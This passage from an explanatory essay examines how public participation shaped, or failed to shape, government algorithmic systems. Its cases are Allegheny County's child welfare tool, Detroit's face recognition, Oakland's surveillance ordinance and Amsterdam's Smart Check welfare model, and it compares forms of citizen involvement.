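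The study draws on 22 documents about three American cases. It compares each document's description of the public's contribution with what community groups had said elsewhere.

In Allegheny County, an official document on the child welfare tool cites six meetings as evidence of community engagement. The participants named in the county's evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. The meetings covered whether the tool would collect new data. None of the official documents records an objection to treating poverty as a sign of risk, although affected families had raised this objection with researchers.

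In Detroit, the police signed a face-recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spent years organising and spoke at council hearings, but in 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. An ordinance passed in 2021 requires a hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, except in urgent circumstances, which the police themselves define.

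Amsterdam's guide supports the argument, since it kept the Participation Council's input but dropped the council's refusal. But Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the cases can't show how common it is. A demand missing from an official document may still have influenced the officials who wrote it. The claim that Detroit's council did not engage with one activist's argument rests on a local news report, which would have left out much of the debate. The opponents in Detroit also lost a vote among elected representatives, which doesn't mean they went unheard.

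The theory is also hard to refute. When Oakland, the third case, did better, Pandey and Saxena concluded that the trap had moved from whether the city acknowledges opposition to whether it obeys the law. They do say they would be proved wrong if a participatory project, without any outside legal authority, held a government to account for an AI system in use. Smart Check doesn't meet that condition, because the Participation Council changed the model's inputs but could not make the city stop, and the model never got beyond a pilot.

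### A law that allows a city to say no

Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after residents had campaigned against a surveillance centre. Under a later ordinance, the elected city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. This resembles the democratic approval that Green demands. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better result to four conditions:

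- The power to refuse was in the law before anyone proposed a particular system.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, instead of opponents having to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

The commission only advises, and the elected council has the power to refuse. Pandey and Saxena do not name any technology that Oakland turned down under the ordinance, so the case shows that a city can create this power but not how often the city uses it. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

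Under a similar law, Amsterdam's elected council would have had to vote on Smart Check before the pilot, with the Participation Council's letter in front of it. It might still have approved the pilot, but it would have had to weigh the objection in public.

Amsterdam's advisory system has since become weaker in one respect. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the city government's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check. Under the rules for the successor body (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), former members of the Participation Council cannot join. New members may bring fresh views, but none will have attended the meetings on Smart Check.

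### What participants can and cannot decide

The city has used several other forms of participation, which suit different questions.

| Form | Example in Amsterdam | Useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen panel | A panel on image recognition in public spaces | Following a project in depth | Takes a lot of time and involves few people |
| Structured dialogue | Ten discussions for the city's vision on AI | Broad questions about values | Less suited to specific technical questions |
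| Co-design | A route planner developed with people who have limited mobility | Whether a product meets its users' needs | The process can be long and unpredictable |
| Survey | Residents' views on camera images from scan cars | Reaching many people | Participants often have little influence |

Participants can judge the route planner's output themselves. A wheelchair user who tries a suggested route soon finds out whether there are steps in the way. Benefit recipients cannot check a stranger's welfare application like this, because they don't know the applicant's finances and shouldn't have access to them.

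Participants are well placed to help decide whether a city should score applicants and for what purpose. De Zwart suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Participants can also help decide which data to leave out, how many needless investigations are acceptable for each serious error found, and which of the four measures of fairness to use. They could agree with the city beforehand on what would end a pilot, for example if the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did. This agreement would bind the city only if a law or an elected council gave it force.

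Suppose a model flags a woman partly because she has had several addresses. A panel could decide that the city should not count addresses against anyone, but not whether she is entitled to welfare, which depends on her income, savings and living situation. She still needs an official to look at her documents, and someone to appeal to if the official gets it wrong.
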